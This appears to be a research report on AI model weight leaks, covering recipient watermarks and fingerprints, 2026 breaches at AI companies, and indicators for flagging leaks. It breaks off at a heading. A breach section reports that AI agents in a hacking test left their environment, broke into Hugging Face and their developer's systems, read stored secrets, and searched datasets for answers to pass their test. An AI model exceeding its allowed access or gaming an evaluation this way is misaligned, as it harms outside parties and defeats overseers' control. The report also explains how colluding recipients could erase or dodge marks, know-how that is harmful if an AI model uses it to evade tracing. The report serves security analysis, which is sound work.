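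The marked models kept about 97% of their accuracy on average across four kinds of task, but one model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 67.4% to 62.7%, a drop that a paying customer might object to. Both groups tested their own methods, and an outsider might be better at removing the marks than they were.

### Secret prompts

A developer can train each copy of a model to give its own set answers to secret prompts, which researchers often call fingerprints. If a company runs a leaked model behind a website, the developer can't see the weights but can still send the model these prompts. If the model gives the answers meant for one recipient, it probably descends from that recipient's copy.

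In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) train a model to give a chosen answer to an ordinary-looking prompt. To choose the answer, they rank the tokens the model might produce next, skip the most likely ones, which together account for 80% of the probability, and pick one of the next three at random. The answer is unusual enough to recognise, but plausible enough that learning it hardly changes the model. They put 24,576 of these prompt-and-answer pairs into a Llama model with 8 billion weights without much loss of performance.

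Because the choice among the three tokens is random and secret, an unrelated model should give the chosen token at most a third of the time. Its chance of matching on all ten prompts would be at most about 1 in 59,000. With a separate set of ten prompts for each of 5,000 recipients, the chance of at least one false match could still be as high as 8%. Using twenty prompts per recipient would reduce that chance to about 1 in 700,000, but the developer might then have to send 100,000 questions to a company that does not want to answer them.

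Liu and colleagues need far fewer questions because they use the same secret triggers for every recipient and vary only the response. With 128 questions and only the text of the answers, they recovered the complete mark in 234 of 240 trials.

A developer that uses a prompt as proof may also have to reveal it, and other companies running the model can then block it. Nasery and colleagues therefore assume that, in the worst case, each prompt works only once. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports attacks that exploit weaknesses common to many of these schemes and often bypass them.

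The evidence is mixed on whether fingerprints survive changes to a model. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its fingerprints still worked after quantisation and that most survived fine-tuning. *ForgetMark* (2026), which trains a model to forget certain answers and uses the gaps to identify it, found that the fingerprint resisted merging with another model but gradually faded as fine-tuning continued. A model that contributes a tenth of a merger leaves a weaker trace than one that contributes half, so *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) tests mergers in which the marked model makes up between 10% and 90% of the mixture.

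### When recipients compare their copies

Two recipients who work together can defeat the marks much more easily than one. Their copies are identical except for the marks, so subtracting one file from the other shows where they differ. If the developer changed only a few weights, the recipients can find and overwrite them. Spreading the marks over a large part of the model makes this harder. If the developer instead identifies each copy by its responses to secret prompts, the recipients can put each incoming question to both copies and refuse to answer when the responses differ.

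Someone with two differently marked copies of a model can damage the marks without understanding them by averaging the two files. *AquaLoRA* (2024) describes a test of this on image generators, in which each mark was a string of bits. The averaged model nearly always kept the bits that the two marks shared, but where they differed, the result was close to random.

Two random 64-bit strings agree in about 32 places. If two recipients averaged their copies, the string read from the result would match each recipient's string in those 32 places and, by luck, in about half of the others, or about 48 of 64. To catch the pair, the developer would have to allow 16 wrong bits, which would create an 18% chance of matching an unrelated file to somebody. *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026) reports a similar problem with sound recordings, where averaging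 only two marked copies could badly disrupt tracing and a failed trace may point to an innocent user.

Liu and colleagues try to solve this with Tardos codes, which make some values in the recipients' strings rarer than others. If an averaged copy contains a rare value, only the few recipients who have that value could have contributed it. With their standard mark, they identified every member of groups of up to 20 among 100 recipients, but only of groups of up to five among 10,000. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) reports detecting up to eight colluders in one setting, but the number varied across settings.

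A developer can also mark a model by reordering its parts. Many units inside a layer are interchangeable, so the developer can shuffle them, and adjust their connections to match, without changing the model's answers. The order stores the mark. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes marks of this kind in Llama models, with room for 64 bytes in the version with 7 billion weights. Averaging two copies with different orders would mix unrelated weights and probably ruin the model. But a recipient who knows about the method can shuffle the units again, erasing the mark without harming the model.

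### What marks could have shown in the known leaks

The best public evidence on whether Meta marked LLaMA's weights is Matthew Di Ferrante's finding that the leaked files matched the official ones. A byte-for-byte match with another recipient's copy would rule out marks unique to each recipient, but The Verge doesn't explain how he compared the files. If he only compared some of the model's answers, he could easily have missed a mark. His result therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that Meta didn't put such marks in the weights.

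Presser downloaded LLaMA from Meta's own server, but his copy can't show whether Meta marked its copies. He probably used the leaker's link, so if Meta had prepared a marked copy for each link, he would have received the same marked copy as the leaker.

Marking LLaMA would have been inconvenient but possible. Storing a complete set of files for each of 5,000 recipients, for example, would have taken almost 1.2 million gigabytes. Meta could have marked one file in each set and stored the others once, but two recipients who compared their copies would then have known which file to alter to remove the mark.

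Mistral said that Miqu had a watermark, but not whether it was different for each customer. The leaked files used an average of 3 to 5.7 bits per weight, and the recent tests suggest that a good mark identifying the recipient could survive that level of compression. Such a mark would have identified the customer but not the employee. To narrow the search further, the customer would have needed its own access logs, or a differently marked copy for each person who could read the files.

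In NovelAI's case, the intruders stole the developer's own copy, so a mark could not have identified them. But if Anlatan had marked the copy at each storage location differently, it could have learned which location the thieves had reached, and the public might now know whether the weights were in the GitHub repository.

### Counting marked copies before a leak

Tracing is a lagging indicator, because the developer has no mark to read until the leaked model turns up. Before a leak, the developer can measure the share of outside copies that have a unique mark. A target of 100% would be reasonable even then, since an unmarked copy can leak without being traced. The count should also include old versions. *BlackCATT* (2026), which covers models trained jointly by several parties, points out that a participant might leak an earlier version with weaker protection.

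The developer can also test whether its marks are readable. One employee could quantise and fine-tune a few marked copies, and a colleague could then try to name the recipients from the marks. Like Anlatan's possible list of credentials, these measurements show how well prepared the developer is but don't predict when a leak will happen.

Marks could still prevent some leaks by making recipients afraid of being caught. In the earlier example of 1,000 recipients who each have a 0.1% chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. If marks deterred half the potential leakers, the chance would fall to 39%. They would have to deter nine out of ten to bring it to about 10%.

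The evidence that marking copies deters leaks is weak. *BlackCATT* argues that colluding participants remain deterred because they can't reliably estimate their chance of detection, but this claim isn't based on measurements of how people behave. The known leaks don't settle the question either. LLaMA leaked although Meta had emailed recipients download links that it could probably trace, and Miqu leaked although Mistral had watermarked it. But both leakers may have been unaware of the risk of being traced, and nobody can count the people it deterred.

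A mark can't deter people who don't know it exists, so the developer would have to tell recipients that their copies are marked. It would also have to keep the key secret and state in the contract what happens if a copy leaks. Telling recipients about the mark would encourage a determined leaker to look for it. The warning is more likely to stop someone like the "over-enthusiastic" employee Mensch described, who may not have thought about being identified.

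## Other breaches at AI companies and whether weights were taken

We can compare the five leaks with incidents in which outsiders got into an AI company, or the company published something by mistake, but the weights apparently stayed inside. The 2022 thefts from GitHub and Okta are of limited use for this comparison because neither company's main business was AI models. In 2026 there were several breaches at companies that hold valuable weights.

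Some of these breaches are more informative than others. If the intruder had no way to reach the weights, it is unsurprising that they didn't leak. The most useful comparison is a breach in which the intruder could have taken the weights but didn't, though outsiders can rarely tell whether a breach was of this kind.

### Claude Code: source code published by mistake

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic released a routine update of Claude Code through a public software registry. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the update included a file meant for internal debugging, which pointed to an archive of the tool's full source code on Anthropic's cloud storage. An outsider, Chaofan Shou, soon found the file, and within hours people had copied the code to GitHub.

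Anthropic blamed the leak on human error in packaging the release and said it was not a security breach. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the leak did not expose Claude's weights, and Black Belt News Network reports that the code contained no confidential data from the underlying model. Since the tool runs separately from the model, Anthropic has no reason to package the weights with it.

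A company is also unlikely to ship weights this way by accident, because the files are so large. At about 40 characters per line, 500,000 lines of code come to 20 megabytes. The files of Llama 3.1 405B are about 40,000 times as large, and somebody would probably notice an update of that size. But the Claude Code update only had to contain the archive's address. A link to a storage folder full of weights would be just as short, and if the folder didn't ask for a password, anyone could download them.

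Anthropic had made a similar mistake before. Nolan writes that an early version of Claude Code exposed its source code in February 2025, and that a few days before the 2026 leak the company had left almost 3,000 internal files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of its next model, Mythos. No one has reported that any of these mistakes released weights, but they show that files can become public without an intruder, as may have happened with Llama 3.1 405B.

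Anthropic then had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations of the code removed from GitHub, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*. One programmer had already used AI tools to rewrite the code in other programming languages, and those versions stayed online.

### Mythos Preview: unauthorised use of a running model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding security flaws. Anthropic gave access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could strengthen their defences first.

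*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private chat group, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor, had been using the model since the day it was announced. The group reportedly guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

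The group apparently sent requests to a running copy of the model, so Anthropic could cut them off. The article's headline uses the word "leaked", but nothing in the article suggests that the group had the model's files.

But Anthropic could only do that once it knew about the group. According to Bloomberg, the group still had access when the story appeared, and the wording of Anthropic's statement suggests the company may have learned of the problem from the journalists. So the case shows a failure of access control, but it is weak evidence about how well Anthropic protects its weights.

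David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, which made such an incident almost inevitable. He also concluded that if a random chat group could get in, China must already have done so. His argument about numbers is reasonable, but his conclusion about China is speculation. Even if he were right, it would mean that China could use the model, not that it had the weights.

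### Break-ins at Suno, OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 a hacker gave journalists internal data from Suno, an AI music company. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* describes source code that appears to date from 2023 and 2024, with instructions for collecting songs from other websites and notes on how many hours of audio came from each. The hacker also claimed to have accessed information about hundreds of thousands of customers, including payment data.

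It isn't clear how the hacker got in or whether they could have accessed Suno's weights. No report appears to show that the weights left the company. The hacker took the kind of material that was in NovelAI's repositories, and NovelAI's weights leaked, so the two cases are reasonable to compare, though little is known about Suno's. If the hacker found an old copy of Suno's files, any weights stored with it would have belonged to models that Suno had since replaced.

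More is known about OpenAI. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, covers two intrusions there. In 2023 an outsider got into the company's systems and took details about its model GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels (workplace chat rooms) open to the whole company.

The security company Hacktron AI says that in July 2026 three of its researchers broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and from there reached some internal systems, including the single large repository that holds most of OpenAI's code. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) describes the intrusion as part of security testing. Hacktron shared its findings with OpenAI, which thanked the researchers and took steps against similar attacks.

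OpenAI told Reuters that this repository does not contain its weights, and that the company keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. Former employees still worried about the main repository, because anyone with access to it could see the inner workings of many of OpenAI's projects. An intruder might have learned a lot about the company's methods without getting a model.

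In late October 2026 another security company, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked into Anthropic and read Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described the accessed data more narrowly, mentioning some business contacts and basic user account records. Neither description includes weights.

### Breaches at GitHub and Hugging Face

GitHub and Hugging Face store private files for many other companies, so a breach at either could expose several developers at once.

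After the May 2026 breach, GitHub published a statement in Japanese, *調査報告：GitHub Enterprise Serverサイニングキーローテーション* (roughly, "Investigation report: signing key rotation for GitHub Enterprise Server"; Wales, 2026). GitHub had detected the breach itself, and at that point believed the attacker had copied only GitHub's internal repositories. It considered the attacker's figure of about 3,800 repositories broadly consistent with its findings. It had seen no sign that the attacker had reached customers' own repositories, although some of the internal ones contained customer information, such as excerpts from support conversations.

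GitHub's statement doesn't mention AI models. If its assessment is right, an AI developer with a private repository on GitHub was not affected, even if the repository held weights or the passwords to reach them. But GitHub was still investigating and promised a fuller report once it had finished.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face after escaping from a test of their hacking skills. Agents are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks by themselves. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the intruder, which the company had not yet identified, had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's monitoring had detected the intrusion. OpenAI later reported that the agents had downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

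Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, which matters to people who download them. But anyone can already copy a public model, so only private models could have leaked, and Hugging Face didn't mention those in its July disclosure.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary on the fuller report that Hugging Face published on 27 July, says the company identified five customer datasets that the agents had accessed, and no other customer content. This implies that Hugging Face found no access to customers' private models. The company also found no bulk extraction from its database, but the commentary points out that this finding covers only the logs Hugging Face reviewed and can't establish that no data was taken.

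The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. Axios reports that they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. This breach may have come closer to a leading developer's weights than any other in 2026, but the Axios account doesn't mention weights, so it is unclear how close the agents got.

On 27 June, 12 days before the attack on Hugging Face began, a monitoring tool also alerted OpenAI staff to suspicious activity by the agents, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The tool worked as a leading indicator, but nobody had tied its alert to a required action in advance, as Beasley and colleagues recommend doing.

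### No confirmed theft of a leading developer's weights

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that anyone stole or leaked the weights of a leading developer's model after the Miqu leak, apart from the apparent early leak of Llama 3.1 405B. The lack of confirmation doesn't rule out a theft.

The known leaks came to light because somebody posted the files. Several of the breaches in this section also became public because the intruders revealed them. Suno's hacker went to journalists, and both Hacktron and Cathedral announced what they had done. A government or competitor that stole weights would have good reason to keep them to itself. If a thief stays silent, the public learns of the theft only if the developer detects and discloses it.

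If three such thefts had taken place and each had a one in five chance of becoming public, there would be a 51% chance that the public had heard of none of them. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a few thefts could have happened without any public reports.

There is also some evidence that the leading developers could not have stopped a very capable thief. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the Financial Times relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify the report.

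Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers with advanced techniques, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The company added that no leading AI developer had reached the necessary level of security. The existing defences may well work against ordinary criminals.

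### What may have kept the weights in

Companies rarely explain why a breach wasn't worse, so most of the possible reasons are guesses.

| Breach | Likely reason the weights stayed in | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Slack, 2023 | The hacker reached only chat channels | OpenAI's statement |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | The tool doesn't contain the model | How the tool works, supported by news reports |
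| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The group used a running model and had no files | Inference from press reports |
| GitHub, May 2026 | The attacker didn't reach customers' repositories | GitHub's statement during its investigation |
| Suno, reported July 2026 | Unknown | None |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | The agents wanted help with a test | Both companies' assessments |
| OpenAI's code repository, July 2026 | OpenAI stores its weights elsewhere | OpenAI's statement |
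| Anthropic's Slack, October 2026 | The intruders reached chat and account records | Both companies' descriptions |

Separate storage has the best support, because OpenAI specifically said that its main code repository contains no weights. OpenAI had a motive to reassure people, since Reuters was asking about complaints from its employees, and no outsider seems to have checked the claim. The claim is still plausible, because a code repository is an inconvenient place for files of hundreds of gigabytes.

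Storing weights outside the code repository protects them only if an intruder can't find a way to reach them, such as a password left in the code. An intruder may have found one at NovelAI. OpenAI's statement about the contents of its repository doesn't settle whether Hacktron's researchers could have found such a credential. The agents inside OpenAI read 956 secrets, which shows how many credentials an intruder in the right place can collect.

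The size of the we— files probably didn't slow any intruder enough to matter. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the agents' activity inside Hugging Face at about two and a half days. At the 220 megabytes per second that Shawn Presser got from Meta's server, an intruder with access to weights could move about 47 terabytes in that time, enough for more than 50 copies of Llama 3.1 405B. Size would be a better defence in a break-in that lasts minutes, or on a much slower connection. None of the companies appears to have credited file size or a limit on outbound data with stopping a copy.

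In the Hugging Face case, there is evidence that the intruders were not interested in the weights. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass ExploitGym, the hacking test they had been set. A copy of somebody's private model would not obviously have helped them. The motives of Hacktron and Cathedral can only be guessed at, but they are security companies, which can win customers by demonstrating a weakness and would risk prosecution if they took a model.

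In January 2026 a US jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, according to The Indian Express. A thief who wants a company's AI technology may take documents like these instead of weights, because they can help a competitor build its next model, while stolen weights provide only the current one. But it isn't clear whether the employee could have accessed any weights, so he may simply have taken what he could reach.

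## Which indicators would have flagged each leak beforehand

The known leaks and breaches suggest seven quantities that a developer could monitor. Each needs a threshold that someone could have justified beforehand, and testing them fairly also means counting how often each would have raised a false alarm.

### Seven candidate indicators

| Indicator | Unit | Data source | Possible threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
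| Outside holders | People outside the company who can open the files | Approval list and reports from recipients | 100 people |
| Marked copies | Share of outside copies with a recipient mark | Delivery records | Anything below 100% |
| Link traffic | Data served through one link, divided by the size of the full set | Storage server logs | 2 full sets |
| Storage credentials | Accounts, passwords and tokens that can read the weights | Permission settings | One credential meant for code that also opens the weights |
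| Outbound data | Gigabytes leaving the machines that hold the weights | Network logs | 1% of the model's size per year |
| Forum requests | Posts per day asking for the files | Searches of public forums | Ten times the usual number |
| Early copies | Outside copies, and days left until release | Delivery records and release plan | One copy in the last 30 days |

The thresholds already suggested for marked copies, link traffic and storage credentials can be set without estimating how often leaks happen, but the limit of 100 outside holders depends on a guess about how likely each holder is to leak the files.

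The outbound limit covers only transfers the developer did not intend, because the first delivery of a gated release would otherwise exceed it. The 1% figure comes from RAND's 2024 study of weight security, which appeared after five of the six leaks considered here, so those developers couldn't have taken the figure from it.

The threshold for forum requests is the least reliable, because interest in a model jumps at every launch and a tenfold rise from one post a day means very little. A developer would also have to start counting early, because boards such as 4chan delete old threads.

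For early copies, 30 days is simply a period in which a company could afford to keep extra staff on duty.

### How the indicators score

In the table below, "before" means the developer could have seen the indicator cross its threshold before the weights leaked. "Likely before" means the same, but based on indirect evidence. "After" means the indicator changed only once the files were out. "No" means the indicator would have stayed normal or doesn't apply to that kind of leak. "Unknown" means there isn't enough information in public records to tell. The table includes Llama 3.1 405B, although the evidence for its leak is thin.

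| Indicator | Stable Diffusion | NovelAI | LLaMA | SDXL 0.9 | Miqu | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside holders | Before | No | Likely before | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Marked copies | Likely before | No | Likely before | Likely before | Unknown | Unknown |
| Link traffic | Unknown | No | After | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Storage credentials | No | Unknown | No | No | No | Unknown |
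| Outbound data | No | Unknown | No | No | No | Unknown |
| Forum requests | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | After | Unknown |
| Early copies | Before | No | No | Before | No | Likely before |

No indicator would have flagged all six leaks beforehand, and none would clearly have flagged NovelAI or Miqu. All eight entries marked "before" or "likely before" concern copies that the developer had chosen to hand out or was preparing to publish. Stability AI knew that more than a thousand researchers had Stable Diffusion. Meta has not published how many people it gave LLaMA to, but access requests averaged about 700 a day over the following months, so it had probably approved more than 100 people within the first week.

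The evidence for the entries on marked copies is weaker. Hugging Face normally serves the same files to everyone with access to a repository, so the researchers who downloaded Stable Diffusion or SDXL 0.9 there probably received identical copies. In LLaMA's case, the leaked files matched the official ones. But unmarked copies make a leak more likely only if a mark would have deterred someone from leaking.

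All of these counts measure exposure, so they could have helped a developer decide how widely to share a model, but not when to intervene.

Link traffic and outbound data are more direct signs of copying than the other indicators, but they are worse at flagging leaks. Traffic on LLaMA's download link would have exceeded its limit only days after the torrent appeared. When a recipient leaks a model, the files usually go from the recipient's machine to the public without passing through the developer's network.

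Storage credentials are the most promising indicator for NovelAI, but the entry is "unknown" because there is no public account of how the intruder reached the weights. If the intruder used the account of an employee who needed the weights for work, a list of credentials would have looked normal.

Mistral had sent Miqu to only a few customers, so well under 100 people may have been able to open the files. The model was also unannounced, so outsiders could hardly have asked for it before it leaked. The data that might have helped, such as a record of a large upload from an employee's computer, was in the customer's logs.

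Public records leave 18 of the 42 entries unknown. The developers could probably fill in most of them, since forum requests are the only indicator that depends on data they wouldn't normally keep.

### How the risk grows with the number of holders

The threshold for outside holders comes from the formula already applied to early copies. If each of *n* holders independently leaks the files with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

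| Assumed chance per holder | 100 holders | 1,000 holders | 5,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If *p* is 0.1%, as assumed in earlier examples, a developer that wants to keep the risk below 10% can have at most 105 holders, hence the threshold of 100. The maximum is about 1,050 holders if *p* is 0.01%, and only 10 if it is 1%. A company that sets a limit is therefore making an assumption about *p*, even if it doesn't discuss it.

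About a thousand researchers held the Stable Diffusion weights, and there was one known leak. That ratio overstates the leak rate per holder, since Stable Diffusion is in the sample only because it leaked. A fair estimate would also count the holders of every model that did not leak, which would lower the rate by an unknown amount.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Holders' risks tend to rise and fall together because only some models attract leakers. Suppose half of all models never leak because nobody is interested in them, while each holder of the other half has a 0.2% chance of leaking. The average chance per holder is still 0.1%, but the chance of a leak with 1,000 holders is about 43% instead of 63%. The formula therefore tends to overstate the risk for an average release and understate it for a model that many people want.

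The risk of a leak also depends on how long recipients keep the weights. LLaMA's first recipients had the files for less than a week before the leak, whereas Mistral's customers may have had Miqu for about four months. If each holder has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in any week, the chance that at least one of 100 holders leaks them within a year is more than 99%. A developer could count holder-weeks, so that recipients who delete their copies early add less to the total.

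### Breaches that released no weights

The seven candidates also need checking against the breaches of 2023 to 2026 in which no weights are known to have got out.

The number of outside holders depends heavily on who counts as one. Thousands of people could probably use Claude Mythos Preview, so a count of users would have been far above the limit of 100. A count of people with access to the files would probably have raised no alarm. That would have been correct for the weights, but it would have missed the unauthorised use.

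The storage-credentials indicator might have raised an alarm before the intrusion into OpenAI, in which the company's own agents read 956 stored secrets. It is not public whether any of those secrets gave access to the model weights. If one did, the indicator would have crossed its threshold without a known leak. The alarm would still have been useful, because the agents did break in and removing the excess access could have limited what they reached.

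Monitoring the volume of outbound data would probably not have flagged the accidental release of Claude Code's source code, because the code came from a storage archive that was much smaller than a large model and presumably separate from the weights. In the GitHub breach, copying about 3,800 repositories could have triggered an alarm for unusual traffic, although no weights are known to have been lost. A limit on all of a company's traffic would raise many more alarms unrelated to weights than a limit on the machines that hold them.

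The early-copies indicator would not have flagged these breaches, since none of them involved a model on its way to an open release. The marked-copies and link-traffic indicators had little to measure, because the companies were not known to be handing out files. Forum requests for Mythos may well have risen after Anthropic announced it, but no count appears to exist.

These results are mildly encouraging for narrowly defined counts. But the breaches mostly hit companies that kept their best models on their own servers, so they can't show how often the indicators would give false alarms during gated releases.

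### Gated releases that did not leak

Gated releases without a leak would make a better comparison, but they are hard to find. In 2019 OpenAI let four research organisations study the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, before publishing its weights that November, and no leak appears to be on record. From May 2022 Meta offered OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, to researchers who applied, much as it later did with LLaMA. OPT-175B had not leaked by March 2023, if Vice was right that LLaMA was the first proprietary model from a major technology company to leak.

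If the four organisations received GPT-2's files, the early-copies indicator would have given a false alarm in the month before its release. OPT-175B may have had more than 100 outside holders, but the number isn't public. The model was also far too large for most people to run, which may have kept it safe, and none of the seven indicators measures that.

Two releases are too few to estimate a leak rate. If a share *r* of all gated releases leak, the chance of seeing 20 in a row without a leak is (1 − *r*)^20, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 14%. Twenty releases without a leak are therefore consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. With only two such releases, the upper limit is 78%, and getting it below 5% takes 59 releases. These figures assume that the releases are a random sample, but people mainly remember the famous ones.

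The early-copies indicator fired, or probably fired, in all three leaks that happened shortly before a planned release. Three leaks are too few to show how reliable it is, because an indicator that catches only 37% of such leaks would still have a 5% chance of catching all three.

### False alarms and hindsight

As in the earlier example of 100 developers, most alarms are false if leaks are uncommon. Suppose 10% of gated releases leak, and an alarm goes off for 90% of the releases that leak and 40% of those that don't. In 1,000 releases, the numbers would be as follows.

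| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No leak | 360 | 540 | 900 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 450 alarms, or 20%, come before a leak. An alarm is still informative, because the risk of a leak without one is less than 2%.

Whether it is good enough for 20% of alarms to be useful depends on the response. If a leak would cost a developer $2 million and a response prevents half of all leaks, responding to an alarm saves $200,000 on average. Checking who can open the files costs far less than that, so four unnecessary checks for each useful one are acceptable. Cancelling a research programme may cost far more than $200,000. Reducing false alarms from 40% to 10% of safe releases would raise the share of useful alarms from 20% to 50%.

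Hindsight also affects the choice of indicators. The list includes link traffic because the LLaMA leaker's link came with the files, and storage credentials because thieves took NovelAI's model. An indicator's fit with the case that inspired it is weak evidence that it works. A fair test would fix the list and the thresholds now and apply them to future leaks.

The apparent leak of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 comes closest to such a test. By the end of 2023, someone could have concluded from the Stable Diffusion and SDXL 0.9 leaks that the days before an open release are risky, and the Llama case fits that pattern. But that person would also have warned about every other open model whose developer sent out early copies.

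The hindsight objection applies less to some thresholds than to others. Banning tokens in code that give access to the weights makes sense even if nobody attacks, but the limit of 100 holders is based on an invented probability.

### What RAND recommends counting

RAND's study gives numbers for several of these indicators. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, national security agencies and the security industry. They listed 38 ways of stealing weights and described five levels of security, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the one before. Level 3 should stop criminal hacking groups and disloyal employees.

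At level 3, RAND would allow up to 100 people to run their own programs on the weights, as long as there is a limit on how much data they can take out. Up to 50 could work with the weights directly on a network with no outside connection, and 20 could make copies. These limits are more useful than a single count of storage credentials because they separate people by what their access lets them do.

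The numbers come from expert judgement, and the experts disagreed. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a reduction unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND had no statistics showing that companies with 100 authorised people suffer fewer thefts than companies with 200.

RAND also recommends keeping all copies in a few central places, which would have helped Anlatan if it had left the weights somewhere its code could access. But level 3 forbids giving any third-party service access to the weights, which is hard to reconcile with sending files to a thousand researchers or to a customer. RAND mentions "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of a leading model leaking, citing LLaMA and Mistral, but the limits on employees would not have prevented either leak.

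For customers who need to run a model on their own premises, RAND suggests a sealed device that stores the weights and answers requests but has no function for exporting the weights. With such a device, Mistral's customers could have kept their data in-house, and nobody there would have had a file to upload. RAND placed this measure at level 5, the highest, and knew of no existing product of this kind in 2024.

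The study describes another possible alarm, a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alert when anyone opens it. The file sits on a server that no employee has reason to use, so false alarms should be rare. But the trap works only if the thief finds the fake before the real weights, and many of the experts considered such traps ineffective.

RAND also cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Companies could therefore count reports from colleagues, and RAND recommends training staff to make them. However, people may have noticed the behaviour only after the theft, and the figure leaves out employees who behaved strangely but stole nothing.

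### Limits on outbound data

RAND's limits on outbound data rely on the size of large models. At level 3, people who run their own programs on the weights could together take out less than 1% of the model's size per year. For a 1,000-gigabyte model, that is less than 10 gigabytes a year, or about 27 megabytes a day. At that rate, a thief would need more than a century to copy the whole model.

A useful copy may be much smaller than the original, because the thief could take only 4 bits of each weight, or only some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth the size of the stored files. Even at a tenth of the size, the theft would take ten years.

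RAND's examples aren't entirely consistent. RAND suggests that each approved researcher might receive 1 gigabyte of output per month. A single researcher using all of it would take out 12 gigabytes a year, already more than 1% of a 1-terabyte model. The study also mentions a maximum of 50 accounts, which could together export 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the model. The quotas are therefore safe only if researchers leave most of them unused, if the model is much larger, or if a separate limit covers all accounts together.

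The method hardly works for small models. Stable Diffusion is about 2 gigabytes, so a 1% limit would allow 20 megabytes a year, roughly the size of a few photographs. Nobody could do research under that limit. Under RAND's monthly quota, one person could take the whole model in two months. RAND studied only the most capable models and acknowledged that such limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

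At level 4, the limit would cover all connections, including the one that carries answers to customers, and the hardware would enforce it. RAND suggests a limit of 5% of the model's size per year, which is about 137 megabytes a day for a 1-terabyte model. If an average answer takes up 2 kilobytes, one protected installation could send about 68,000 answers a day, so a popular service would need many installations. This helps explain why the experts disagreed about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would seriously harm legitimate use without stopping thieves.

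Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes the measures the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's safety scale, and its security measures are meant to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a government. They include more than 100 controls. Two people have to authorise access to the weights, so a single stolen password should not be enough to gain access.

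Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold model weights, and its systems can block a transfer if unusual traffic suggests a theft. The company called these limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until even a thief who had taken over much of its network would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before someone noticed.

The longer a company takes to notice a theft, the tighter its limit on outgoing data has to be. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 200 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. If the security team needs a day to react and wants to lose no more than a tenth of the model, the limit has to be about 1.9 megabits per second, which is slower than most home internet connections. If the team can react within an hour, the limit can be about 45 megabits per second. Faster detection therefore allows a higher limit,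 which is less disruptive for staff who move data for ordinary reasons.

Anthropic reports that setting limits forced it to learn how data normally leaves its systems, which also helped it detect and respond to attacks. Unusual traffic is hard to recognise without a record of ordinary traffic. In its full report on the measures, Anthropic expected its first implementation to be imperfect. It doesn't appear to have published the limits or the number of false alarms, so outsiders can't judge how well the indicator works.

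Unlike most of the candidate indicators, this one can interrupt a theft in progress, though a model as small as NovelAI's could easily have been stolen anyway.

### Reporting duties in California and the EU

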